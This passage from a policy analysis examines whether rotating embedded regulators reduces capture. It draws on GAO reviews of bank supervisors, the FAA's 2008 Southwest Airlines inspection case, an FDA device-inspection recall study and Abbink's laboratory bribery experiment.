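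Unlike the NRC, the FDIC pairs its limit with a cooling-off period, but it lasts only two years. An examiner-in-charge could therefore lead a large bank's examinations for five years out of every seven, while the IESBA code allows a lead audit partner seven years out of every twelve. Under a separate rule, examiners who led the examination of a large bank for at least two of their last 12 months at the FDIC can't take a job at that bank for a year.

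A limit on how long team heads serve also requires other posts for them to move to. In 2017 the New York Fed supervised nine of the 13 largest firms, so a team head there could take over another one without relocating. The Richmond and San Francisco Reserve Banks each supervised only one, Bank of America and Wells Fargo respectively. After five years, the head of the Richmond team could avoid relocating only by moving to smaller banks or different work. Finding new posts is probably still easier for team heads than for nuclear inspectors, whose plants are far apart. That may be part of why GAO, which opposed compulsory moves for resident inspectors in 1983, came to favour rotation for bank supervisors.

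The agencies hope to gain different things from rotation. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they wanted staff with "fresh eyes" to look at each firm. OCC policy gives objectivity as a reason, along with cross-training and growth in expertise. An examiner who has led the supervision of three large banks can compare them from experience, unlike someone who has spent 15 years at one bank. The NRC's debate was mostly about the knowledge of a plant that is lost when an inspector moves. At a bank, the rest of the team keeps much of the knowledge about the institution, so the experience an examiner gains by moving matters more.

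### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 the New York Fed commissioned David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to review what it could learn from the financial crisis, especially about bank supervision. Beim later told a Senate subcommittee, according to GAO's summary, that the New York Fed had suffered from weak regulatory capture. He said it had not strictly enforced its requirements because it deferred to the firms it supervised.

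Deference of this kind can arise without any action by the bank, so it might not meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter test of capture. It is also hard to fix with rotation. If deference is a habit of the whole office, a team head who moves from one New York bank to another will still have it, and so will her replacement.

The Federal Reserve responded mainly by changing who made the decisions. The New York Fed reorganised its supervision group after the review to encourage unbiased analysis, according to its president. In 2010 the Board created the programme with horizontal teams and a central committee. A team that has grown too close to its bank now has to defend its proposed rating to people who don't work with that bank.

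However, a central committee can only discuss what reaches it. In 2016 the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that examiners' willingness to share their views depended heavily on their managers. In New York, some team heads forbade their staff to deal with the firm without them and required little documentation, while others encouraged open discussion. At the time, none of the four Reserve Banks that supervised the largest firms had a formal way for examiners to report a dissenting view. GAO held focus groups with their staff the following year and found that some of the problems persisted, particularly in New York and Richmond.

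These findings are a good argument for rotating the heads of teams, for reasons that have little to do with friendship. A head who discourages bad news silences the whole team, however candid the individual examiners are. A five-year limit would eventually remove such a head, but it would also remove a good one, and five years is a long time to wait. In August 2017 the Federal Reserve launched a programme for divergent views across its system. It also planned a channel outside the normal chain of command, which would help examiners without the head having to leave first.

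### How the OCC judged its own risk

GAO's 2019 report gave another reason for rotation, based on economic theory about collusion between a party and the person who is supposed to check it. A bank has less to gain from winning over an examiner who will soon leave, or whose decisions other people review. GAO therefore listed the rotation of staff in key decision-making roles alongside layers of review, appeal rights for junior staff and records of contact with the industry. On this view, it makes sense to rotate the examiner-in-charge but not her team, since a bank would gain most from winning her over.

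Junior examiners have more influence than the argument implies. They can't decide whether to sanction a bank, but they choose what to examine and record. If an examiner who has worked with the same bankers for 15 years stops asking a certain question, her new examiner-in-charge may never learn that there was anything to ask.

The OCC's risk office classed the risk of capture as "actively managed". It based its assessment on two measures, the tone of press coverage about the OCC and whether staff had rotated on schedule. But bad press is likely to come after a supervisory failure, too late to warn of it, and the rotation figures, like the NRC's metric for resident inspectors, show only whether the agency applied its remedy.

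GAO also found that the OCC required its teams to delete drafts of important documents and did not require them to record the internal discussions behind major decisions. GAO was concerned that nobody could spot a biased decision afterwards. These practices also weaken rotation. Loan officers at the Argentine bank became more candid when they expected a successor to expose what they had hidden, but an incoming examiner-in-charge who receives only the final letters can't see which findings her predecessor dropped, or why.

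The OCC rejected GAO's recommendations on both points. It argued that the final documents explained its conclusions, that several people had already reviewed them, and that writing up every discussion would take time away from examining banks. It later moved closer to GAO's position. By 2024, according to GAO, large-bank examiners had to document why they had left a proposed concern or violation out of the final letter. A successor can now at least see what earlier examiners considered and rejected.

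The OCC has one direct test of candour, which it applies when an examiner leaves to work for a bank she recently examined. A second examiner goes through her working papers and records whether the evidence supported her decisions, whether she was too generous to the bank, and whether anyone influenced her improperly. From 2015 to 2017 the OCC collected 86 questionnaires from staff leaving for jobs at banks and carried out 16 reviews. It found possible ethics violations through one questionnaire and one review, and referred the employees to the Treasury's inspector general. GAO found three further cases in which the OCC should have considered a review more carefully, because the employees had worked on matters involving their new employer within the past year.

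Sixteen reviews are too few to show how common bias is, and examiners who leave for a bank are not typical. The OCC could run the same review whenever an examiner-in-charge completes a five-year assignment. It would then also learn about examiners who stay in public service, who would know in advance that a colleague would read their files.

### Moving the examiners out of the bank

An agency can also reduce examiners' closeness to a bank by moving them out of its offices. In 2013 the OCC asked an international group to review its supervision of large and midsize banks. The reviewers worried that examiners might "get stale and become too familiar with the mid-management of the institution" and recommended moving teams from the banks' premises to shared OCC offices where practicable. Their stated aims were better communication, more information sharing among teams and a more flexible workforce,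 but GAO reports that the OCC also moved examiners partly to reduce the perception of capture.

Moving examiners out of the banks' offices would affect the people whom the rotation rule misses. Most examiners who deal with a bank's middle managers every day do not head teams, and the OCC's policy lets most of them stay at one bank indefinitely. In a shared office they would still know the bank well, but they would eat lunch with examiners assigned to other banks instead of with bankers. They could also ask those colleagues whether a practice that their own bank calls normal is normal elsewhere. That would give them some of the fresh view that rotation provides, with no loss of experience.

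Examiners lose informal knowledge when they move out of a bank. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had moved its inspectors into the plants to avoid depending on what the owners told them. A bank examiner probably loses less by moving out than a nuclear inspector, who has to be in the plant to see a leaking valve. Much of her work is reading the bank's internal reports and questioning its managers, and she can do a good deal of that from an office across town. But she will overhear less, and people in the bank will find it harder to speak to her privately.

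In 2017 the OCC reversed its decision to move resident examiners off site. The Comptroller, who heads the agency, said the move was not practical and pointed to the rotation policy and the lead experts who work across banks as controls that protected examiners' independence. But the rotation policy applied to less than a quarter of the large-bank staff, so it could not substitute for working off site for the rest. GAO criticised the OCC because its risk committee had not formally analysed the decision. OCC officials answered that committee members had known about it beforehand and that senior managers discussed it after the announcement.

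The Federal Reserve was moving in the opposite direction. Its officials told GAO the same year that they were increasingly taking staff off the banks' premises, partly to make cultural capture less likely. GAO cites no measurements to support either choice. The OCC and the Federal Reserve could have learned from comparing the findings of teams inside banks with those of teams outside, because for a time each agency had both.

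### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, supervised by the Federal Reserve, and Signature Bank, supervised by the FDIC, failed in March 2023. Both agencies had identified numerous concerns at these banks as early as 2018, but neither had issued an enforcement action. Because the agencies had been slow to act on problems their examiners had seen, GAO studied how supervisors escalate their concerns. It reviewed documents from 60 banks and interviewed 109 examiners.

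A comparison of the three agencies doesn't clearly show that rotation makes supervisors tougher. Both the OCC and the Federal Reserve rotated the heads of their large-bank teams every five years. GAO found no case in its sample where the OCC failed to escalate a concern that met the OCC's criteria for escalation. The Federal Reserve was slower. It downgraded one large institution in June 2022 and took about ten months to issue an informal enforcement action. It began an informal action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank collapsed eight months later.

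Other differences between the two agencies may explain this. The OCC had enforceable standards for governance and risk management at large banks, while the Federal Reserve had only guidance. GAO thinks the lack of enforceable standards may have contributed to the delay at Silicon Valley Bank. OCC policy also called for presenting enforcement actions to banks within 180 days whenever possible, while the Federal Reserve had no deadline for complex cases and had to coordinate with state regulators. Tenure rules would not necessarily have solved these problems, even if they had worked as intended.

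Good evidence on the effect of rotating bank examiners is scarce. GAO's case for rotation rests on theory, standards for internal control, and interviews. A direct test would compare what examiners report about the same bank before and after a new examiner takes charge, as Jin and Lee did with restaurant inspectors. Large banks are poorly suited to this test because, with 28 banks and a five-year limit, the OCC would make only five or six scheduled changes of examiner-in-charge a year, and each bank is unusual in its own way.

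The smaller banks that the FDIC supervises would be a better place to study rotation. The FDIC examines more than 2,800 of them at intervals, and since 2019 it has not let anyone lead more than two examinations of the same bank in a row. This produces many changes of examiner on a schedule unrelated to the bank's condition. The comparison would be imperfect because the FDIC had informally rotated examiners before 2019. It would also provide little evidence about examiners who work with the same bank all year. But it could show whether new examiners give lower ratings, and whether the banks they downgrade later get into trouble.

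### The FDIC's case managers

In 2020 GAO treated the FDIC's case managers as a safeguard against capture among examiners, but found that the safeguard could fail. Case managers are supposed to catch reports that depart from the examination plan. In a sample of eight small-bank examinations, two reports did not address all the high-risk areas in the plan, even though the paperwork for both recorded that the examiners had followed it.

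Four years later GAO looked at how the FDIC oversaw its case managers. The FDIC required its examiners-in-charge to rotate, but not the case managers of the banks it examined continuously. The case manager is a primary point of contact for each of these banks, makes sure the supervisory strategy is appropriate, develops programmes to correct the bank's problems, and coordinates all communication with it.

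GAO interviewed the FDIC teams examining four institutions. Examiners at two said managers had changed or deleted substantial findings without consulting them. One examiner-in-charge learned that findings were missing only when he saw the final report as it went to the bank. Examiners from two institutions also described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with banks that may have been inappropriate.

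These accounts are worrying but hard to weigh. GAO promised the examiners anonymity because some feared retaliation, so the FDIC could not respond to individual accounts. The FDIC also complained that GAO had relied on interviews without considering other views or the documents. In one example, examiners described managers who had added a violation to a report without supporting evidence, which is poor practice but hardly favours the bank. The accounts are not tied to how long the case managers had served, so they do not show that long tenure caused the behaviour.

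The FDIC rejected rotating case managers. Its policy requires rotation for staff who have lead responsibility for examining a bank, deal routinely with its officers and have a presence on site. Case managers work in regional offices and visit only for occasional meetings, so the FDIC argued that the policy does not apply to them. It described case managers as a separate line of defence against capture and said that GAO had overlooked its other controls. It also questioned the comparison with the other two agencies, which have no similar post.

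GAO accepted part of this. It corrected its report to say that case managers are not required to be on site, and it limited its recommendation to the banks under continuous examination because a rule for all case managers could be onerous. It otherwise kept its position, because it now had reason to think that the managers meant to guard against capture might be at risk of it themselves.

The FDIC is right that a case manager is less exposed than an examiner who works in the bank. But its rotation rule makes the case manager more important to the bank over time. The examiner-in-charge changes every five years, while the case manager can stay, and after a decade may have the longest relationship with the bank of anyone responsible for its supervision. A bank that wants to build a close relationship with one person at the FDIC would therefore have an obvious reason to choose the case manager.

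One reasonable argument for keeping case managers in place is that, when a new examiner-in-charge arrives, the case manager remembers which promises the bank has broken. Changing both in the same year would be risky, but the FDIC could stagger the rotations so that a new case manager starts halfway through an examiner's five years. Rotating case managers should cost little. They already handle portfolios of banks from regional offices, so two of them could swap banks without relocating, much as the NRC's headquarters project managers could swap plants.

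Rotation would still be a slow remedy for the problem examiners described, because a new case manager can delete findings as easily as a long-serving one. GAO separately recommended that FDIC managers formally consult the examination team before making substantive changes, and document any disagreement. This process would expose an unjustified change within weeks, whoever made it. The FDIC generally agreed with the recommendation, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve already hold such consultation meetings.

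GAO's online list, which covers developments up to August 2025, still showed both as open priority recommendations. On rotation, GAO recommended only that the FDIC *consider* a requirement, which would apply just to banks under continuous examination. In 2024, those were 55 of the roughly 2,900 banks that the FDIC supervised.

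## Airline maintenance inspectors after the Southwest case of 2008

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, admitted that one of its supervisors had let Southwest Airlines fly planes that had missed a safety inspection. Soon after, in 2008, it refused to rotate its supervisors. Investigators reconstructed the case almost day by day, and their account can be used to examine what a tenure limit would have changed.

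Most FAA airline inspectors work, often for many years, in an office that oversees a single airline. In the Southwest office, a principal maintenance inspector supervised the staff who checked the airline's aircraft maintenance. An office manager ranked above him, and a regional office ranked above both.

### The uninspected planes

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights. Such an order, called an *airworthiness directive*, has the force of law, and a plane that misses a check may not fly until it has been inspected.

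On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed a required check for cracks on dozens of planes, 46 by its final count, and it told the FAA supervisor the next day. According to the Department of Transportation Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), he did not ground the planes but encouraged Southwest to use a voluntary disclosure programme, which spares an airline a fine if it reports a violation, stops it at once and fixes the cause. Southwest filed the report on 19 March and said it now complied, but it flew some of the planes until 23 March with the supervisor's knowledge. From the day it first told him, the planes made 1,451 flights with about 145,000 passengers. When Southwest finally inspected them, it found cracks in five.

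The programme let the supervisor accept and close a disclosure without anyone else's approval, so the office manager did not realise how serious the violation was. The supervisor later admitted that he should have grounded the planes, but said he had thought this would have "negative consequences for the FAA". If that was his real motive, he was protecting his own agency as well as the airline, and he could have had the same motive at any other airline.

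His closest known tie to Southwest was an inspector who had reported to him at the FAA. The inspector left the agency in September 2006 and, within two weeks, became Southwest's regulatory compliance manager. In that job the former inspector ran the airline's system for following directives, handled its voluntary disclosures and represented it to the FAA. The two former colleagues then dealt with the March 2007 disclosure, one for the airline and the other for the FAA.

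### What colleagues had already reported

Bobby Boutris, an inspector under the supervisor, had been objecting since 2003, according to his testimony in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the transcript of a hearing on the case. In December 2003 he found that Southwest's records for engine directives were inconsistent and hard to follow. He wanted to open a formal investigation, but the supervisor allowed only a letter of concern. In 2006 he found similar faults in the records for one of the airline's 737 models, and the supervisor again refused to let him open an investigation.

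In January 2007 the supervisor assigned Boutris to inspect Southwest's system for following directives. Southwest's managers asked for a different inspector, but Boutris complained to the office manager and kept the assignment. In February he told the airline he would also check the records of individual planes. The inspection was due to start on 15 March, the day Southwest reported the missed checks. Boutris believes the airline searched its records because he was about to inspect them.

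The regional office had plenty of warning too. Scovel (2008), in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, his testimony as the department's inspector general, went through the earlier reviews and complaints:

| When | What reviewers or the office manager found | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | One questionable disclosure, and a damaging conflict between the supervisor and the office manager | Nothing |
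| November 2005 | The supervisor had let Southwest change its maintenance programme without FAA approval for at least two years | Nothing that Scovel could find |
| December 2005 | The supervisor had issued five mild notices where he should have started enforcement | Nothing that Scovel could find |
| June 2006 | A "tense" relationship between the two managers | Recommended an action plan and team-building |
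| April 2007 | Relations had worsened, the supervisor was trying to minimise enforcement, and he had condoned the flights in March | Moved him to another office without disciplining him |

The FAA treated Boutris more harshly. After he reported the March flights, an anonymous complaint about him reached the office through the supervisor, who said it came from Southwest. Managers took Boutris off his inspection duties for five months while they investigated, and nobody substantiated the complaint. Anyone in the office deciding whether to speak up could compare the two outcomes.

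### The rotation proposal and its price

The inspector general asked the FAA to rotate supervisory inspectors periodically. The FAA answered that it was not practical to make inspectors and their families relocate regularly, and it gave estimates of the yearly cost of moving everyone in a group every three years:

| Who would move | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Principal inspectors | $12 million |
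| Principal inspectors and managers | $27 million |
| All flight inspectors | $129.3 million |

The inspector general had asked only for supervisors to move, so the FAA's largest cost figure was for a proposal he had not made. He had not asked for a three-year cycle either. At the same cost per move, rotating principal inspectors every five years would cost about $7.2 million a year. The FAA may still have been right that the money would do more good elsewhere, but in its reply it did not compare the cost with any estimate of the benefit.

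The DOT Office of Inspector General accepted that money and logistics were constraints and suggested alternatives. The FAA could add a check for overly collaborative relationships to its existing evaluations of airlines, reassign the inspectors who had formed them, and give inspectors more integrity training. Such a check looks for these relationships directly, whereas a tenure limit uses time as a proxy for them.

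At the hearing in April 2008, the committee's chairman, James Oberstar, promised a bill that would make inspectors wait before they could work for an airline. In July the House passed the Aviation Safety Enhancement Act, which included a two-year cooling-off period and a five-year limit on how long a principal supervisory inspector could oversee one airline. The bill never became law. The FAA, which had agreed to a two-year cooling-off period, put its own cooling-off rule into effect in 2011. Congress then wrote a similar restriction into the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 but left out the tenure limit.

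The 2012 act bars an airline from using a former inspector to represent it before the FAA if he inspected that airline, or oversaw its inspection, in the previous two years. He can still work there and advise colleagues on what the office is likely to accept. But the restriction would have kept the supervisor's former subordinate out of the role he took in 2006.

### Auditing the offices that had not changed

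The Secretary of Transportation had meanwhile appointed a five-member panel to examine the FAA's approach to safety. The panel met more than 400 FAA employees in four months. Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues (2008), in *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation*, its final report, accepted that long relationships raise the risk of capture, especially where inspectors deal with one airline full time. But they thought that detailed knowledge of an airline was valuable too, and that compulsory moves would serve no useful purpose in most cases. They proposed to review the offices where the risk was highest, in four steps:

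1. The FAA identifies each single-airline office whose team of managers has stayed the same for more than three years.
2. It sends in a team of experienced managers from elsewhere in the agency, who are visibly independent of the office.
3. The visitors examine how the office behaves, including how its staff handle disagreements about enforcement.
4. If the visitors conclude that the office needs fresh eyes, the FAA's leaders can break up its management team. Otherwise everyone stays.

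Time in post therefore triggers a review instead of a move. The FAA keeps managers who are doing well and pays only for the visits and the few moves that follow. Managers also know roughly when outsiders will come to read their files, which might improve their records, just as the prospect of a successor improved the Argentine loan officers' ratings. The effect is probably weaker, because a visiting team soon leaves, while a successor has to deal with whatever the previous manager left behind.

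Stimpson and colleagues also suggested ways to find troubled offices before any three-year mark. One was to look at which inspectors start enforcement actions. They heard that at one office a single inspector had started most of the actions against a major airline, although his colleagues presumably saw much the same maintenance. The panel reasoned that either he was too harsh or they were too lenient, and that someone from outside should find out which. Several airline officials called such people "rogue inspectors", but some of these inspectors struck the panel as articulate and professional.

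Reviewers would have to read an airline's voluntary disclosures and check whether it had fixed the causes. Counting the disclosures would not be enough, because the count depends on both how many problems the airline has and how many of them it reports. An honest airline with few problems can file as many reports as a careless one that hides most of its own. At Southwest, checking for fixes would have been revealing, because the airline broke four directives eight times between December 2006 and March 2008.

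If the trigger applies only to teams that have remained intact, replacing one manager restarts the count for everyone, and a supervisor could stay for 15 years among changing colleagues without prompting a review. Counting each manager's time separately would close this gap with little extra work.

A more serious weakness is that a review achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it. The FAA sent a team to the Southwest office in 2006, and the team saw the conflict there. Stimpson and colleagues thought the agency had mistaken a dispute about how to enforce the law for a clash of personalities. The FAA told the two managers to get along, without settling which of them was right. The proposed review would have a better chance because its members would come from outside the region and would look at conduct as well as working relationships, but they would still have to persuade the FAA's leaders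 to move somebody.

### Would a tenure limit have caught this case?

Whether a tenure limit would have moved the supervisor before Southwest reported the missed checks in March 2007 depends on the length of the limit. According to Boutris's testimony, the supervisor was in his post by December 2003, so a three-year limit would have moved him by December 2006 at the latest. A five-year limit, like the one in the House bill, would have moved him in time only if he had started before March 2002. The seven-year limit that then applied to resident inspectors at nuclear plants would have done so only if he had started before March 2000.

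Rotating the supervisor might have been enough to get the planes grounded, since a new one would not have been the former boss of Southwest's compliance manager. But the supervisor was not the only person who let them fly. Boutris testified that the inspector responsible for those planes knew about the problem a week before he did and went along with the supervisor's decision. Boutris also said that after the supervisor left, the new office manager let that inspector fill the post temporarily. Rotation would have done little here if the FAA had replaced the supervisor with someone from the same office.

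The case also gives a reason not to rotate everyone. Boutris recognised the faulty 737 records in 2006 because he had seen the same faults in the engine records two years earlier. If the FAA had moved all its inspectors every three years, he would have left by the end of 2006, before the inspection that may have prompted Southwest to search its files. The inspector general's narrower proposal would have moved the supervisor and left Boutris where he was. Supervisors of large American banks similarly rotate the heads of teams and leave most examiners in place.

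By the end of 2005 the FAA's regional managers had evidence from the supervisor's own manager and from an inspector at another office that he was lenient, so lack of information was not the main problem at Southwest. One advantage of a tenure limit is that it would have moved him even if nobody in the region wanted to confront him. It would also have let the FAA avoid deciding whether he had done anything wrong.

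Some other changes the FAA accepted in 2008 address the failure more directly than rotation or a review would. An office manager must now sign before the FAA accepts a disclosure, so an inspector can no longer excuse a violation alone. The FAA also agreed to alert regional managers to overdue inspections each quarter. In March 2007 the Southwest office was behind on 21 maintenance inspections, including the one covering the airline's system for following directives. FAA inspectors had last examined that system in 1999, and by Scovel's figures the next inspection was due by the end of September 2004. An alert then would have given regional managers a reason to look into it two and a half years before Southwest reported the missed checks, whatever they thought of the supervisor.

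## Two measurements of rotation: medical device inspections and a bribery experiment

Nobody can know what a different supervisor would have done at Southwest, because the airline had only one at the time. Measuring the effect of rotation requires many reviewers, some new to the team and some familiar with it, and an outcome that the reviewers do not record themselves. Two studies have come close to this. George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah compared factory inspections with later product recalls, and Klaus Abbink had students bribe one another in a laboratory in Bonn.

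### Recalls after repeat inspections

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the factories that make medical devices for the American market. Its investigators check, for example, whether a company has properly validated a test or kept control of its suppliers. An inspection has one of three results: no action; voluntary action, which leaves the company to correct the faults itself; or official action, after which the FDA can take formal steps. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality*, by Ball, Siemsen and Shah, matches 4,767 inspections from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants.

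They used a recurrent-event hazard model. The *hazard* is the rate at which a plant issues recalls at a given moment, and the model estimates how much each circumstance raises or lowers it:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate that can vary over time in any way, each $x$ is a circumstance such as the result of the last inspection, and each $\beta$ measures how strongly that circumstance affects the hazard. For instance, a $\beta$ of 0.18 multiplies the hazard by $e^{0.18}$, or about 1.20. Simpler versions of the model track each subject only until its first event, such as a death. The recurrent version keeps a plant in the data after a recall, so later recalls are also included.

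Inspection results helped predict recalls. In one version of the model in the study's appendix, plants had a recall hazard about 27% lower after a result of no action than after a result of official action. But each further visit by the same investigator removed about half of that difference, so by the second or third visit a clean result did little to predict recalls.

The hazard itself also rose with repeat visits, whatever the result of the inspection. It was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after her first, and 57% higher after her third. Ball and colleagues obtained these two figures from a follow-up analysis and not from their main test. The number of visits behind each figure is very uneven:

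| Investigator's visit to the plant | Inspections | Share of all inspections | Recall hazard compared with first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | 67.1% | |
| Second | 1,285 | 27.0% | 21% higher |
| Third | 171 | 3.6% | 57% higher |
| Fourth to sixteenth | 114 | 2.4% | |

The estimate for third visits is much weaker than the one for second visits, which is based on plenty of data. If recalls had followed all inspections at the same rate, only about 100 would have come after a third visit. Recalls were also very unevenly spread, with 92 at one plant over the period. The model adjusts for the company that owned each plant, which makes it less likely that a few troubled plants produced the result, but 57% is still a rough figure. It can't be used to choose between tours of, say, five and seven years, and the 114 later visits are too few to show whether the hazard keeps rising.

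### Which plants see the same investigator again

The FDA did not assign investigators at random. If managers tended to send the same investigators back to the plants that worried them most, recalls would rise after repeat visits even if familiarity had no effect. The appendix contains several checks for this.

Plants with recent recalls tended to have investigators who had been there before, but the link disappeared once Ball and colleagues accounted for other differences between plants. The result of the previous inspection did not predict whether an investigator returned. The clearest predictor was the type of product. Investigators had about a third more site experience at plants whose products needed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, than at plants with the least regulated products. The main model already adjusts for this.

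There is weak evidence that investigators also returned slightly more often for compliance inspections, which are the most likely to follow earlier trouble. When Ball and colleagues kept only the routine surveillance inspections, the hazard still rose by about 26% with each further visit. It also rose when they compared each investigator only with herself, so the rise can't be explained by a few poor investigators making most of the repeat visits.

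These checks make it unlikely that the FDA's choice of plants explains the whole result, but they can't rule out that a manager sent an inspector back to a plant on an unrecorded hunch.

The most surprising check split the 1,570 repeat visits by who had made the previous inspection. In 1,147 it was the same investigator (back-to-back visits), and in the other 423 a colleague had inspected the plant in between. Back-to-back experience raised the recall hazard by about 21% a visit, while experience interrupted by a colleague's inspection lowered it by about 40%. If both estimates are right, knowing the plant helps, and the harm comes from inspecting it repeatedly with no colleague's visit in between.

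There is some reason to doubt the 40% figure. It is a much larger effect than the one Ball and colleagues set out to explain, and 371 of the 423 visits were second visits, so it provides almost no evidence about long acquaintance. FDA offices with enough staff to alternate investigators may also differ from offices without. Still, the simplest selection explanation does not easily account for the direction of the result, because a manager worried about a plant would presumably want an investigator who knew it, whether or not a colleague had been there since that investigator's last visit.

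Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a company that finds a defect and recalls the product is doing what the FDA wants. An investigator who knows a plant well might be better at getting the company to admit defects, so more recalls after her visits could be a good sign. But such an investigator should also grade the plant more accurately, whereas repeat investigators' results predicted recalls less well.

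### Why familiarity might matter after one visit

Siemsen suggested in *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, that familiarity between managers and a returning investigator lets the plant relax its standards. That is possible, but the data do not show investigators going easier on plants they knew, since repeat investigators were as likely as new ones to end an inspection with official action. This comparison covers only the harshest of the three results, so it could miss a gentler tone or a shorter list of faults.

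An average investigator made only two or three of these inspections a year, and the hazard was already 21% higher when she had made a single earlier visit, which leaves very little time for a friendship to form. Friendship fits no better than Jin and Lee's two explanations for restaurants, which are that inspectors go back to the places where they found problems last time and that managers learn what one inspector looks for. Either would also explain why a colleague's visit helps, since the colleague looks elsewhere and the plant can't prepare for one person's interests.

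These results have limited implications for embedded staff because the investigators were visitors. An investigator's second visit is not the same as a resident inspector's second year, and nobody can convert the 21% into the yearly loss of candour that the toy model of tour length needs. The drawbacks of rotation also differ, because FDA investigators seem to need little familiarisation time, whereas a resident at a nuclear plant needs a year or two. In most versions of the study's statistical model, an investigator's experience at other plants had no measurable link with recalls, and newcomers' results were the most informative.

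The value of an interruption probably does carry over. A bank or a nuclear regulator could keep its embedded reviewer in place and have a colleague from elsewhere carry out one major inspection a year without her. In 1983, GAO suggested that the NRC's resident inspectors spend two weeks away from their plants. If the NRC had also sent in an inspector from elsewhere during those two weeks, someone new would have looked at the plant too.

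### A hundred fewer recalls

Ball, Siemsen and Shah examined two policies. Under rotation, no investigator would inspect the same plant twice. Under sequencing, an investigator could return, but not for two inspections in a row. They estimated that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, and cost the FDA about $800,000 more in travel. The projection is based on the idea that the extra recalls that follow repeat visits would disappear if every visit were a first visit.

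The 21% and 57% figures alone do not produce a fall that large, so the projection probably also draws on other parts of the model. If the hazard after fourth and later visits is the same as after third visits, the mix of visits in the table makes average hazard about 9% higher than if every visit were a first one. Rotation would then cut recalls by about 8%. If 100 recalls are 20% of the yearly total, the total is about 500, and 8% of that is about 40. Even if every recall had followed a second visit, removing the extra 21% would have cut recalls by only 17%.

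The travel would cost $8,000 per recall prevented if the estimate of 100 is right, and $20,000 if the number is closer to 40. Rotation looks cheap at either figure, because a recall must usually cost the manufacturer more than that, even without counting the harm to patients. The estimate assumes the FDA has enough trained investigators within reach of every plant to keep sending new ones.

Sequencing would change fewer assignments, because it affects only back-to-back visits, which were 73% of repeat visits. It would also keep any benefit from inspectors' knowledge of a plant. If the result for visits with a colleague in between is even partly right, sequencing is the better policy.

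### A game of bribes

On 17 June 1998 the German federal government issued a directive on preventing corruption in its administration. The directive required federal employees in posts especially open to corruption, such as public procurement, to be rotated every five years, according to *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4. Nobody had good evidence that this would work. Abbink (1999) pointed out in *Staff Rotation* that bribes are hidden, so no one can count them before and after a reform. Governments also tend to introduce rotation after a scandal, when officials are being careful anyway.

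Abbink therefore tested the idea with students at the University of Bonn in March 1999, and in 2004 he published the results as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. Half of the participants played firms and half played officials, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. They played 30 rounds for real money, counted in a currency called talers. Each round went as follows:

1. The firm can offer the official between 1 and 9 talers. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers, even if she refuses.
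2. If she accepts, she receives three times the amount. There is then a 0.3% chance that both players are thrown out and lose everything they have earned.
3. The official chooses between an honest decision, which pays each of them 36 talers, and a harmful one, which pays the firm 56 and her 30. The harmful decision also takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

If the firm offers 6 talers and the official accepts and makes the harmful decision, each ends the round with 48 talers, 12 more than without the bribe. The other participants lose 48 talers in total, twice the pair's combined gain.

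But once the official has the money, the honest decision pays her 6 talers more than the harmful one. If she and the firm will never knowingly meet again, she has no selfish reason to keep her side of the bargain, and a firm that expects this won't pay. A fixed pair can solve this problem because the firm can reward a favour with another bribe in the next round and stop paying after an honest decision.

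Abbink had data from an earlier experiment in which the same two people played together for all 30 rounds. For the new one he kept the rules and paired firms and officials at random in every round, as an idealised form of rotation:

| | Same pair throughout | New pairing every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
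| Average earnings per person per round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |

Rotation reduced average bribes by 44% and harmful decisions by 67%. Firms in fixed pairs offered 3.43 talers more after a harmful decision than after an honest one, which shows that they used the next bribe as a reward. When partners changed, the gap shrank to 1.20 talers.

When the pairings changed, officials were about as willing to take bribes as before, but they more often made the honest decision after taking the money. Rotation in the game worked by making a bribe less likely to get the briber the decision they wanted.

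The experiment was small, with 54 people in the new sessions and 36 in the old ones, and Abbink did not assign people at random between the two conditions. The differences are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it is less clear how far they apply to a real rotation rule. In the game, the firm faced a new official every round and could not tell who she was. Under a five-year rule, a firm deals with the same official for five years, so for most of that time the two are closer to Abbink's fixed pairs than to his changing ones.

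The game also leaves out most of the drawbacks of rotation. A new official was just as good at her job as the old one, because she only had to choose between two options with known payoffs. She had no cases to take over and no records to read, so she could not uncover what her predecessor had done. The prospect of being found out by a successor is what made the Argentine loan officers more honest. Nobody had to move house or train a replacement. Abbink acknowledged this, and added that officials who have to master several posts may need better education and higher pay. He thought governments should weigh these drawbacks against the fall in corruption.

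For embedded reviewers, the absence of friendship in the experiment matters more. Abbink's participants were anonymous, and corrupt pairs kept cooperating because they expected the next payment. A resident inspector who likes the plant's staff may go easy on them without expecting anything, so expecting less time with them would not change her behaviour in the same way. If a reviewer does expect a reward, it is more likely to be a job than a bribe, and the company can offer her the job after her tour ends. A cooling-off period blocks that reward, but rotation alone does not.

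### Repeating the experiment

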